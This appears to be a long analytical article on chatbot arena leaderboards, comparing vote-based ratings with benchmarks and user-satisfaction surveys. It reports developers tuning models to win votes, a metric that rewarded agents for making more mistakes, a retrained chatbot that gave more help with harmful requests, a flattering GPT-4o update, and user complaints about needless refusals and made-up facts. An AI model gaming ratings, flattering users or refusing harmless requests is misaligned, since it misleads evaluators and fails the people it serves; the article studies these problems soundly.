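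The two benchmarks at the top of the table most resemble an arena. Both ask a language model to judge whole answers to open-ended requests, and these judges share some human preferences, including one for longer answers. WildBench's 0.95 shows that a cheap automatic test can nearly reproduce the voters' ranking. It can't show whether the preferred chatbots were more capable, since the judge and the voters may make the same mistakes.

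Answer length predicted ratings slightly better than progress on 12 benchmarks did. In individual battles, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. That share was 57% when the longer answer was less than 1.2 times as long as the other, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of this preference for longer answers was probably justified. In 21% of cases, the lowest-rated chatbot, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, gave answers of fewer than 150 characters, which is too short for many requests.

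Skill at competition mathematics barely affected the ratings, although 12% of the classifiable questions were about mathematics. The chatbot that Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 trained scored 66.7% on AIME, while NVIDIA's scored 21.7% with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. Yet people ranked Muse's chatbot eighth of the ten. It had learned to reason at great length before answering, and in 8.6% of its battle answers the reasoning used up all the space allowed, so the site had to ask it for a final answer.

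Everyday mathematics questions may also be too easy to separate good models, so a model that can solve much harder problems gains little from them. Jung and colleagues used two language models to mark 2,143 Arena battles over mathematics problems with a definite answer. Both chatbots were right in 67% of these battles, and only one was right in 23%. When only one was right, voters chose it 74% of the time, so accuracy mattered. But voters also picked a winner in 56% of the battles where both were right. These made up about 38% of all the battles, more than the 23% where only one chatbot was right.

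### Retraining on the votes

In the second stage of the experiment, Huang and colleagues gave each agent the records of its own chatbot's battles, including the votes, and three more days to improve it. They then reran the benchmarks and opened a new arena, with NVIDIA's unchanged chatbot as the baseline. Eight of the ten chatbots gained on the baseline in the style-controlled ratings, and the median change across all ten was a gain of 28 points.

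Chatbots that improved more with voters tended to improve slightly less on the benchmarks. The correlation between the two changes was −0.19, but it would be strongly positive if ratings followed ability closely. The correlation between benchmark progress and rating in the new arena was only 0.30.

The DeepSeek-trained chatbot gained 172 rating points but only 4 percentage points in benchmark progress, while its median answer grew from 61 to 508 tokens. The chatbot that MiniMax M3.1 Flash trained gained 68 rating points, but its benchmark progress fell from 57% to 39%. Much of that fall was due to format, because 1,435 of its 1,584 GPQA answers lacked the final "Answer:" line that the marking software looks for, an omission a human reader would hardly mind. But the chatbot also got worse at following precise instructions and gave much more help with harmful requests. It had become less versatile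 by most of these measures, yet voters preferred it.

Longer answers do not explain every gain. The chatbot trained by Step 5 Preview rose 98 points with answers about as long as before, and the Astra-trained one kept its place with answers 40% shorter. According to their records, the agents also fixed incomplete answers, repetition and needless refusals. Voters could notice these improvements, but a test that checks only final answers to exam questions would probably not detect them.

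The correlation of −0.19 is weak evidence because it comes from only ten chatbots, and the true value could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.5. Benchmark results also changed by a median of only 2 percentage points, so there was little improvement for the ratings to reflect. The result therefore doesn't show that ratings are unrelated to ability. It does show that a chatbot's rating can rise a long way while its measured ability stays almost the same, so a rising rating is poor evidence of growing versatility.

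### General capability

A simpler explanation for most of the correlations between ratings and test scores is that a general ability affects both. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a general intelligence lay behind all of them. Maimon and colleagues cite a 2024 analysis by Ilić and Gignac that found a similar pattern in language models, with one dominant general factor in their test results. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of their benchmarks and human judgments rose and fell together.

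Models with more parameters, more training data and newer methods are usually better at summarising, programming and chatting. If this general capability correlated at 0.93 with both Arena ratings and average test scores, it alone would produce a correlation of 0.86 between the two. It would also explain why a single task such as HotpotQA can predict the ratings so well. Maimon and colleagues did not adjust their comparison with Arena for model size or release date, and could hardly have done so reliably with 13 models.

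*RSI Arena* rules out model size and release date as explanations, since its chatbots were the same size and appeared at the same time. It can't rule out a general factor, because an agent that is skilled at training will probably improve a chatbot in many ways at once. The correlation depends heavily on the Astra-trained chatbot, which may be an example of this.

Someone choosing a model often doesn't need to know why versatile models are rated higher. If general capability raises both ratings and breadth, a model rated 300 points above another will very probably be better at most tasks, whatever the voters had in mind. General capability is much less helpful for choosing among the top models, which are similar in age and overall ability. They differ largely in what each is good at, and a user can learn almost nothing about those differences from a gap of a few points.

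### Is an even profile worth anything?

A general factor can make high average scores common among highly rated models, but a model with a high average can still be much weaker at some tasks than others. Most of the evidence doesn't address how evenly models perform across tasks. For example, Huang and colleagues used the median, which would stay the same if a chatbot's five worst scores out of 12 all fell to zero.

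Maimon and colleagues come closest to testing the link between versatility and ratings. They measured how much each of 13 models' scores varied across eight skills and compared this with the model's Arena rating. The correlation was 0.08, so models with uneven scores were rated about as high as those with even scores. GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Cohere's Command R all had high ratings, but of the three, only Command R had even scores.

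This comparison doesn't hold average skill constant, and doing so could change the result completely. If models with higher average skill tended to be more uneven, with a correlation of 0.5, the study's other correlations would imply a correlation of −0.48 between unevenness and rating among models with the same average. If the better models tended to be more even, with a correlation of −0.5, the figure would be +0.75. An overall correlation near zero is therefore compatible with a penalty for unevenness, a reward for it, or neither.

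Nobody appears to have compared models that have the same average ability but differ in how evenly it is spread across categories. Researchers could adapt Frick and colleagues' router to do this. One version would send prompts to models of similar strength in every category, and another would use the best models in some categories and poor ones in others. Both versions would have the same average test score, and arena visitors would vote on both.

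A plain Bradley–Terry fit gives two models the same rating if they have the same average win rate over Arena's prompts against the same opponents, however unevenly their wins are spread across categories. For example, one model could win 55% of its battles in every category, while the other wins nearly all its programming battles and fewer than 40% of the rest.

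## What happens when developers aim for the rating

A developer can raise a model's rating by making the model more useful, but there may be easier ways. A high place on the leaderboard attracts customers and investors, so developers have a reason to work on whatever wins votes. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that when a reward depends on a number, people find ways to raise the number that do little for what it was supposed to measure.

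On Arena, a developer can test many private versions of a model and release the one with the best score, train on the site's prompts and votes, or tune answers to voters' taste. Any of these can also make the model better. But they make the rating a less accurate measure of satisfaction to the extent that what wins votes differs from what pleases people in everyday use.

### The best of 27 versions

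*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined these practices using records of about two million battles and 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on Arena. Their interest began in late 2024, when one of Cohere's models seemed to appear in fewer battles than its rivals.

The researchers collected 5,864 battles from the site between January and March 2025 to find models in private testing. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 unreleased models from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google, seven from Amazon and none from academic labs. Including the leaderboard for images, Meta had 43. The researchers identified each model's developer from the model's description of itself, which can produce mistakes. They couldn't see the private scores, so we don't know how Meta used its results.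 We also don't know how many of the 27 were versions of the same product.

Suppose all 27 were equally good. Their measured ratings would still differ by luck, with a standard error of about 347/√n points after n votes, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes. On average, the highest of the 27 ratings would be about two standard errors above the true value. A developer that published only the best score would overstate its model's rating by about 13 points after 3,000 votes, or about 22 points after 1,000 votes, Arena's current minimum.

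A 13-point advantage raises a model's expected win rate against an equal from 50% to only 51.9%, which no user would notice. But 13 points is nearly twice the seven-point gap between the top two models on the text leaderboard in November 2026. The overstatement due to luck would shrink to about six points if the chosen version collected another 3,000 votes after its release.

Real differences between the versions change this calculation. If their true ratings have a standard deviation of σ, their measured ratings have one of √(σ² + 6.3²), so the best score is further above the average. Most of that lead is real, however:

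| Best of 27 versions, 3,000 votes each | Equally good versions | True ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points |
|---|---|---|
| Best score's lead over the average version | 13 points | 42 points |
| Part that reflects a better version | 0 | 38 |
| Part that is luck | 13 | 4 |

Singh and colleagues count the whole lead as bias. Arena replied that any substantial gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. Arena is right if "better" means more popular with its voters. But the practice is still unfair to a rival that submits only one version, and popularity with voters is not the same as user satisfaction.

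For example, suppose that half of the real variation between the versions comes from qualities that matter in everyday use and half from qualities that only help win comparisons. Of the best version's 42-point lead, 19 points would then come from the first kind, 19 from the second and 4 from luck. A rival's single version could be just as useful and still be rated 23 points lower.

The size of the effect in practice is disputed. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, although a summary in the same paper gives 100 points for ten versions. Arena objected that the result depends on how much variation between versions the researchers assumed, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. That is close to the 14 points we would expect from luck alone among 50 equally good versions. For 20 versions to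 produce a gain of 50 points, their true ratings must have a standard deviation of about 26 points.

The researchers' own submissions provide a little evidence on this. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models in between. Arena pointed out that the confidence intervals overlapped. Errors of that size would separate two identical models by about 12 points on average, so a 17-point gap is unremarkable, but it shows that luck can easily move a model several places. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. That gap is slightly larger than chance would usually produce, but a single pair can't show how much versions typically differ.

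### Who receives the prompts and votes

Private testing also gives developers data, because a developer that runs its own model for Arena receives every prompt Arena sends to that model. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one private version to 19.4% with three.

Models also differ in how often they appear in battles. On 28 February 2025, the day after its release, GPT-4.5 took part in 34 of the 100 battles that Singh and colleagues collected. One of Google's unreleased models reached a similar share on another day, while the highest daily share for any model from the non-profit Allen AI was about 3%. These figures exaggerate the usual differences because they are each developer's highest daily share in small samples. Arena responded that it shows the best models more often to improve visitors' experience.

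Singh and colleagues estimate that, over the whole period, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data, Google 19.2%, and 41 fully open-source models together 8.9%. Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9%. Much of this disagreement is about definitions, because the researchers count "open-weight" models separately. Anyone can download the parameters of these models, but their licences are more restrictive. They received another 29.7%, which brings the total for open models to 38.6%.

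Arena also retires models, often without announcing it. In March and April 2025, 205 of the 243 public models had almost no battles, but Arena officially listed 47 models as retired. Retired or inactive models made up 80% of proprietary models and 88% to 89% of open ones.

A retired model's rating reflects the prompts users sent while it was in battles. Between April 2023 and January 2025, the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% to 43.5%. A model unusually good at other languages would have gained from this only if it was still in battles. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths differed between two kinds of task, and found that removing one model halfway through changed the ranking. They chose extreme differences, with one model beating another 90% of the time on the first task and 20% on the second, so the simulation shows that retiring a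 model can change a ranking, but not how much retirement has distorted Arena's ratings.

### Training on Arena's data

Many Arena prompts are repeats, which should make Arena easier to train for, though new visitors also keep writing new prompts, unlike in a fixed exam. In 197,217 single-prompt conversations with Cohere's models, removing duplicates eliminated about 20% of the prompts, and 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

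To find out how much a developer could gain from such data, Singh and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on three different mixes of data. They kept the amount of training the same and varied the share of data that came from Arena battles. The rest of the data was Cohere's own, for training models in following instructions, working in several languages, mathematics and programming. They then tested the three versions on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. For Arena-Hard, GPT-4o chose between each version's answer and one from Llama 3.1 8B.

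| Training data from Arena | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. If human voters had produced the same results, the gain would have been worth about 200 rating points. Arena objected that the results didn't come from human voters, since Arena-Hard uses fixed prompts and an AI judge. Singh and colleagues defend the test by noting that its rankings correlate at 98.6% with Arena's. But that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena data, because training for a test can make it a worse predictor. *RSI Arena* offers more direct evidence because it used human voters. Most of its chatbots gained rating points after retraining on votes, while their benchmark results hardly changed.

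Singh and colleagues conclude from the MMLU scores that the gains were specific to Arena. But the scores mostly recovered after falling by 2.1 points, and we would not expect training on conversations to teach a model many new facts for an exam. The Arena data may have taught it to answer open-ended questions better, which would please users elsewhere too. A more informative test would have compared the three models on requests from people who had never used Arena.

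### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, and a version of it called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" entered the leaderboard in second place. People could download only a different version.

In a statement that the software developer Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, Arena responded that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's battles, promised to change its policies and added the downloadable version to the site, where it ranked 32nd.

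Surge AI, which sells human evaluation and therefore competes with Arena, reports that the experimental Maverick, when asked "what time is it?", gave several bulleted options with bold text and emoji but didn't answer the question. This is one example chosen by a critic, but it fits with how the model fell when Arena adjusted its ratings for emoji and tone.

The votes were probably accurate, because visitors preferred the experimental version's answers. The rating misled readers because they thought it described the model they could download. The 30-place difference suggests that tuning for votes can change a model's rank a lot, although Meta may have changed more than the model's style. Nobody measured whether people would have been happier with the experimental version after using it for a month. The same month, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, so a style that users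 like at first can cause problems later.

### What Arena disputed, and what it changed

In a study published at the end of April 2025, soon after the Maverick episode, Singh and colleagues accused Arena of having an unstated policy that let a few favoured developers test many versions privately. Arena replied that its rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January, more than for OpenAI or xAI.

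Both sides are partly right. The rules were public, but Arena promised in its reply to state explicitly that developers could test several versions, which suggests the policy had not been clear. An equal right to test is also of little use to a developer that doesn't know about it or has only one version to submit. Cohere's own tests were partly experiments for the study, so their number is weak evidence of how Arena usually treated smaller companies.

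Singh and colleagues kept their main claims. The revised paper includes the confidence intervals that Arena had complained were missing and a separate analysis of identical and different versions. When they presented *The Leaderboard Illusion* at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later in 2025, they still argued that selective publication biased the ratings and that developers were fitting their models to Arena.

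They had made five recommendations. Arena has adopted one of them fully, judging by Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, its current policy:

| Singh and colleagues' recommendation | Arena's current policy |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Only the developer receives the results of private tests |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no stated limit |
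| Retire equal shares of open and proprietary models | No such rule |
| Choose the pairs of models that would reduce uncertainty most | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

Arena also made changes to address lucky scores. At first, LMArena marked a score as "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and removed the label after 2,000 new votes. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of any model it tested anonymously as "preliminary" until the model has enough new votes, though it doesn't say how many. The label warns readers that a score may be lucky, but it can't correct for a developer choosing the version that best suits voters' taste.

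The rules now also cover the Maverick problem. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before a model's general release must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. Arena removes the model if the released version differs. Developers must also keep a listed model available for at least 30 days.

Arena seems to have become less open with its data than it once promised. In mid-2025, LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* committed the company to sharing all the votes behind the public leaderboard from 1 July. The current policy promises only parts of the data. Outsiders can check the method, but they can't fully reproduce the ratings without all the votes.

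### Careless and dishonest votes

Votes can also be unreliable when no developer has changed a model to raise its rating. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) took about 55,000 public Arena votes and replaced 10% of them with random ones to imitate careless voters. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five, and the third did not move.

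Random votes narrow the gaps between models without favouring any of them. If 10% of votes are random, a gap of 100 points shrinks to 90. Most of the movement therefore probably came from chance in a small dataset where many models were close together. With more votes, the same share of random votes should change the order less.

Dishonest votes are more harmful because they all favour the same model. If 10% of the votes in a model's matchups went to it regardless of its answers, and it won half of the others, its win rate would be 55% and its rating would rise by 35 points. When Zhao and colleagues simulated dishonest votes at this rate, all three models they tested rose by at least four places. Collecting more votes doesn't help if the dishonest share stays the same.

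These experiments assumed that Arena had minimal checks, but it already had protection against bots and limits on votes per network address. Arena has since strengthened its filters. In July 2025, it began discarding more votes on very common prompts, which removes about 10% of all votes and means developers gain less from training a model on those prompts. Another filter removes conversations in which a visitor tries to find out which model is answering, and affects less than 4% of votes. In September 2025, Arena added a check for people with statistically unusual voting patterns. In January 2026, it began applying its filters more consistently, which barely affected the rankings.

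That result is reassuring about the votes the filters can catch, but it doesn't show how many bad votes remain. Careless voting is especially hard to detect because honest people often disagree. Zhao and colleagues asked four motivated computer science students to rate answers to open-ended questions, giving them clear instructions and unlimited time. The students agreed little more often than they would by chance, and sometimes less. A filter that removed everyone who disagreed with the majority would remove people with unusual tastes as well as careless voters.

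### Does optimisation for arenas persist?

Private testing was common before the dispute. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 tests of unreleased models by the time Arena reached three million votes, compared with just over 400 public models. Arena still runs these tests. Under its current policy, it shares conversations from them with developers to help improve their models, and it guarantees only that at least 20% of battles will be between two public models. Up to 80% of battles could therefore include a model that the public can't yet use elsewhere.

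Nobody appears to have repeated Singh and colleagues' count of private models in 2026. Arena's public log does show some developers submitting one version after another. Amazon had five dated versions of an experimental Nova chatbot on the text leaderboard between October 2025 and March 2026, and Baidu had three previews of ERNIE 5.0 there before a January version. These submissions gave the developers repeated opportunities to learn what Arena's voters like. They aren't evidence that the developers were selecting lucky results, because the scores were public and developers release updates for many reasons. Together with the *RSI Arena* experiment from autumn 2026, the log makes it likely that developers are still optimising for votes, but we can't tell how much of the current ranking this explains.

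Arena has also started to use measures other than votes. Since June 2026, its Agent Arena has ranked models on longer tasks partly by what happens during a session, such as whether the user downloads a file or has to correct the model.

Developers could aim for these measures too, and a badly designed one could reward the wrong behaviour. Agent Arena's original "steerability" score measured whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model therefore had more chances to earn credit if it made more mistakes, and it earned none if it got everything right the first time. Arena changed the score in September 2026 to include replies that needed no correction.

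## Arena ratings compared with what users say about the products they use

Even if nobody tried to influence arena ratings, they would reflect how people judge answers, whereas customers judge whole products. Suppose the café owner subscribes to the assistant whose lease summary she preferred. She reaches its message limit halfway through rewriting her menu. Later, she finds that it has lost the list of allergens she gave it, and it refuses to help her write a stern letter to a late supplier. Then she learns that the lease summary gave the wrong notice period. She would probably cancel for these reasons, none of which could have affected her vote.

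### What users complain about

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) surveyed AI assistant users about what frustrated them most and sorted 170 replies by theme. The last column of this table is based on how arena battles work, not on the survey.

| Complaint | Share of replies | Would a voter notice it in a battle? |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up facts and sources | 22.4% | Only by checking |
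| Refusals and content filters | 15.3% | Yes, if the prompt triggers one |
| Forgetting earlier instructions | 10.0% | Rarely, since most battles are short |
| Usage limits | 8.8% | No |
| Slow responses | 8.2% | Partly |
| Ignoring instructions | 7.6% | Usually |
| Wordiness | 7.6% | Yes, but longer answers tend to win |
| Repetition | 5.9% | Rarely, since most battles are short |
| Poor reasoning | 4.7% | Only by checking |
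| Agreeing instead of correcting | 2.9% | Rarely |

The counts are rough, because the researchers sorted the replies themselves and didn't test whether someone else would sort them the same way. Still, forgetting, limits and slowness came up 46 times, and a vote contains little or no information about any of them. Made-up facts, the most common complaint, are among the hardest faults for a voter to spot. Thirteen people complained about long preambles and unnecessary lists, which fits the suspicion that a style can win arena battles but become tiresome in daily use.

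The researchers also asked what people wished their favourite assistant had or did better. The most common of the 159 requests were for creating images and video (15.7%) and for memory that lasts between conversations (11.9%), which a battle between two text answers can't test. Only 8.8% were for better factual accuracy.

Arena ratings also don't account for price. On LMArena's text leaderboard of 22 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting was four points ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash, so voters should prefer it 50.6% of the time. The median cost of a task was $0.24 for Claude and about $0.01 for Gemini. The leaderboard now shows these costs beside the ratings.

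### A survey of seven products

Awan and colleagues collected 388 responses in late 2025, mainly through Reddit forums about AI and productivity and through professional networks. The first 151 people chose from a checklist of five products. Many of them wrote in DeepSeek or Mistral, so the researchers added both to the list. The main results come from the 237 people who answered after that change. Respondents rated every product they had used in the past six months from 1 (extremely dissatisfied) to 5 (extremely satisfied).

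| Product | People rating it | Average satisfaction | 95% confidence interval | Extremely satisfied | Dissatisfied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 45 | 3.80 | 3.50–4.10 | 24% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 139 | 3.78 | 3.60–3.97 | 27% | 19% |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 3.78 | 3.51–4.04 | 18% | 5% |
| Gemini | 88 | 3.51 | 3.31–3.71 | 13% | 17% |
| Grok | 26 | 3.50 | 3.14–3.86 | 12% | 12% |
| Mistral | 19 | 3.32 | 2.72–3.92 | 21% | 21% |
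| Llama | 21 | 2.95 | 2.39–3.52 | 14% | 33% |

A test of all seven products together found a difference too large to be likely by chance (p = 0.012), mostly because of Llama's low score. The researchers then compared all 21 pairs of products, using a stricter threshold because with so many comparisons some will look significant by luck. No pair differed significantly at that threshold.

The researchers conclude that the top three products satisfy users about equally. The averages are close, but the sample is too small to show that satisfaction is equal. The difference between Claude and ChatGPT could be anywhere from 0.33 in ChatGPT's favour to 0.37 in Claude's. Their tests treated the ratings of different products as coming from different people, although most respondents had used several. Comparing the ratings each person gave to different products would have been a more sensitive test.

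Products with the same average rating can also differ in how satisfied their individual users are. ChatGPT and DeepSeek both averaged 3.78, but ChatGPT had more delighted users and nearly four times the share of dissatisfied ones. Based on these figures, someone who mainly wants to avoid a bad product might prefer DeepSeek, though only 40 people rated it.

The largest difference in the survey was between two groups of ChatGPT users. The 100 people whose first AI tool was ChatGPT gave it 4.16 on average, while the 39 who had started with something else gave it 2.82. This 1.34-point gap is larger than the 0.85-point gap between Claude and Llama.

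Awan and colleagues suggest that people judge an assistant by the expectations their first one gave them. Alternatively, people who started with ChatGPT and disliked it may have stopped using it, leaving mostly contented users to answer the survey. Some of those who started with another assistant may also try many products because they are hard to please.

This gap makes the product averages hard to compare, because 72% of ChatGPT's users had started with it, against 29% of Claude's. If only 29% of ChatGPT's users had started with it, and the two groups had kept their scores, its average would have been 3.21 instead of 3.78. We don't know how a different mix of users would have affected Claude's average. An arena avoids this problem by hiding the names, but its ratings then leave out the effect of knowing which product one is using, which apparently matters a great deal to satisfaction.

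ChatGPT's paying users averaged 3.87 and its free users 3.72, a small difference that could easily be due to chance. Subscribers may get a better service but also expect more from it.

About 80% of respondents used AI every day, and many were developers or students. Such keen users are probably more like Arena's voters than the general public is. That makes the comparison with Arena somewhat fairer, but it also means neither source covers casual users well.

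### The same months on Arena

LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* shows the overall text ranking in mid-October 2025, around the time of the survey. Survey respondents rated products, but each developer had several models on Arena, so this table uses each developer's highest-ranked model. Models could share a rank when the votes did not clearly separate them.

| Product | Satisfaction | Developer's highest-ranked model | Arena rank |
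|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3.80 | Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 1 |
| ChatGPT | 3.78 | GPT-4.5 Preview | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 3.78 | DeepSeek V3.1, among others | 11 |
| Gemini | 3.51 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 |
| Grok | 3.50 | Grok 4 Fast | 11 |
| Mistral | 3.32 | Mistral Medium 3.1 | 18 |
| Llama | 2.95 | Llama 3.1 405B | 76 |

The rank correlation between satisfaction and Arena rank is 0.82. With seven products, a correlation below about 0.79 could easily be chance, and this one is only slightly above that. Without the bottom two products, it falls to 0.44, which is much too weak to distinguish from chance with only five products. Users and voters agreed that Llama was behind, but the comparison doesn't show that they agreed about the leaders.

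Awan and colleagues see a gap between benchmark rankings and satisfaction, because the order of the leading models keeps changing while surveyed users rate the leading products about the same. But the ratings behind those ranks were also nearly equal. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 1,451 points and the tenth model had 1,434, so voters would have preferred Gemini in only 52% of battles between the two. The votes and the survey both suggest that the best models were hard to tell apart. The gap appears mainly when people treat a difference in rank as a large difference in quality.

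Gemini fits least well. It has the highest-rated model on Arena, but its users were less satisfied than those of three other products. This may be because many of them were using a different model. Google's lighter model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ranked 18th, and 62% of the Gemini users surveyed were on the free plan. If many of them usually got answers from Flash, their satisfaction would match Arena's ranking much better than the table suggests. The researchers didn't ask which model people used, so we can't check.

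For Claude and Gemini, Arena's rankings for particular tasks matched the survey more closely than its overall ranking did. Respondents gave Claude 4.00 for technical and analytical work and Gemini 3.19, a difference that passed the researchers' stricter test. Gemini 2.5 Pro was five points ahead of the best Claude model in the overall ranking, but Claude Opus 4.1 was 70 points ahead of Gemini in web development, enough to win 60% of battles, and 22 points ahead on hard prompts. DeepSeek didn't fit this pattern, since users gave it 3.80 for technical work but its best model was eight points behind Gemini's in web development.

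Both sets of figures describe models that have since been overtaken. Arena's ranking had begun to change by the end of 2025, when Arena added Claude Opus 4.5 on 26 November and Mistral Large 3 on 2 December. By November 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen to 95th place. Satisfaction with the products may have risen much less over that year if users' standards kept rising, as Arena voters' standards did in 2023 and 2024.

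### Are people happier with versatile products?

Awan and colleagues also asked how well each product handled six types of use: content creation, communication, learning and research, technical work, productivity, and business. The average of the six scores is a rough measure of how versatile users think a product is.

| Product | Average of six uses | Best score | Lowest score | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
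| ChatGPT | 3.62 | 3.89 (learning) | 3.37 (business) | 3.78 |
| Claude | 3.47 | 4.00 (technical) | 3.14 (content) | 3.80 |
| Mistral | 3.34 | 3.63 (learning) | 2.79 (business) | 3.32 |
| DeepSeek | 3.30 | 3.80 (technical) | 2.98 (business) | 3.78 |
| Gemini | 3.29 | 3.58 (learning) | 3.08 (business) | 3.51 |
| Grok | 3.14 | 3.58 (learning) | 2.81 (business) | 3.50 |
| Llama | 2.40 | 2.57 (learning) | 2.14 (content) | 2.95 |

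Across the seven products, the correlation between this average and satisfaction is 0.87. Without Llama it falls to 0.55, which can easily occur by chance with six products. Llama's satisfaction score is also hard to interpret because most of its users reached it through other companies' apps and may partly have been rating those apps.

The evenness of a product's scores seems to have mattered less. Among the six products other than Llama, the gap between a product's highest and lowest scores had almost no correlation with satisfaction (−0.05). ChatGPT and Claude users were equally satisfied, although ChatGPT's scores were fairly even and Claude's were the most uneven.

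One likely reason is that people don't depend on one product. Of the 170 respondents who gave complete answers, 82% used at least two and 53% used three or more. Someone who writes code with Claude and letters with ChatGPT has little reason to mind that Claude is weaker at letters. A company that buys a single assistant for all its staff might mind much more.

These figures can only suggest an answer, because they cover just seven products and the same people gave both kinds of score, one after the other. A person who likes a product will tend to rate it highly for everything, including things they rarely use it for. People who gave a product a high score on one of the six questions did tend to score it highly on the others. General liking could explain this, but so could a product that really is good at everything. A better study would measure breadth separately, for example by testing the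 products on the same tasks.

### Votes inside working tools

A survey covers the whole product, but it relies on users' memory. Some researchers have instead put head-to-head model comparisons inside a tool that people already use, so that users vote while doing their usual work.

*Copilot Arena* describes a system that showed programmers completions from two models inside their code editor and recorded which one they preferred. The system delivered more than 4.5 million suggestions from ten models and collected over 11,000 choices. Preferences were similar across programming languages but differed considerably between types of task. The ranking also differed from those of existing evaluations, and the researchers attribute this difference to the particular mix of code and tasks in their data.

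In the last published results, DeepSeek V2.5 shared first place with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and was 42 points ahead of GPT-4o, a lead that corresponds to winning 56% of battles. But on Arena's general text ranking, GPT-4o was 77th and DeepSeek V2.5 was 116th. The most likely reason is that the DeepSeek entry used a mode made for filling gaps in the middle of existing code, which a general chatbot rarely has to do. A general rating can therefore mislead a programmer choosing a completion tool. Because the tasks differed, the comparison doesn't show whether voting at work produces different results from voting on a website.

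SEAL Showdown, the arena built into Scale AI's chat app, is closer to Arena because its users also compare chat answers. Users can decline a comparison before seeing either answer. If they accept, they choose the left answer, the right one, "both good" or "both bad". The app then reveals the models' names, continues the conversation from the winning answer and suggests switching to the model that wrote it.

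The results looked quite different from Arena's:

| Model | Showdown rank among 13 models, September 2025 | Arena overall rank, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 1 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 | 39 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 1 |
| o3 | 9 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 12 | 86 |

Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two lists is only 0.38. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in statistical adjustment rather than from people wanting different things when they use a product. Scale AI's style control differs from Arena's, for example by including loading time. If we use Scale's unadjusted ranking instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro comes first, as it does on Arena, and the correlation rises to 0.67.

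The model o3 accounts for much of the remaining difference. Scale did not reformat o3's output, which often lacked headings or lists, and suspects that this lost the model votes. The two leaderboards also ordered two versions of some models differently. On Arena, the version of Claude Sonnet 4 that reasons at length before answering ranked ten places above the ordinary one, while on Showdown the ordinary version was 42 points ahead. Scale found that the extra reasoning helped on difficult prompts, but that its users rarely sent them. Scale also adjusts for loading time, which lowers the ratings of slower versions.

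*Inclusion Arena* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger project from an AI laboratory linked to the Chinese company Ant Group. At random moments during conversations in two apps, users see answers from two or three unnamed models and pick the best. By July 2025, the researchers had 501,003 usable comparisons from 46,611 people. The conversations averaged about nine turns, compared with 1.3 in Arena's early data, so users had more chance to notice when a model lost track of the conversation.

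The two apps are Joyland, where people chat with invented characters, and T-Box, which offers practical tools. One of them, apparently Joyland, supplied 98% of the comparisons. The ranking therefore mostly shows which models people enjoy as characters. It reflects satisfaction with a real product, but the café owner can't use it to judge how well a model handles contracts.

Wang and colleagues found that the votes in their study fit a single scale better than Chatbot Arena's did, with fewer signs of cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. They attribute this to more authentic use. A simpler explanation is that nearly all the votes in their study concern one kind of conversation, whereas Arena's cover tasks as different as poems, leases and code.

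The researchers also removed failed answers and refusals before fitting the ratings. This makes sense for comparing what models write when everything works. But users of a product experience the failures too, and refusals were the second most common complaint in the survey by Awan and colleagues. A model that often refused harmless requests could still rank well, even though the votes came from inside a product.

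### Satisfaction inferred from behaviour

All of these systems interrupt people to ask for a comparison. Agent Arena instead gives each user a single AI agent for a job such as building a website or analysing a file, and ranks models partly by how users respond. Arena reported 160,480 tasks in one week, of which 17.5% involved writing code and 10.8% research.

The original method used three signals of the user's reaction. The first was whether the user last clicked "approve" or "disapprove". The second compared praise with complaints in the user's messages, so that "looks great" counted for the agent and "this is broken" counted against it. The third was the original steerability score, which depended on whether users accepted the agent's corrections. The method also used two technical signals, including how quickly the agent recovered from a failed command. Arena's help pages now list four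 signals, including task completion and the balance of praise and complaints.

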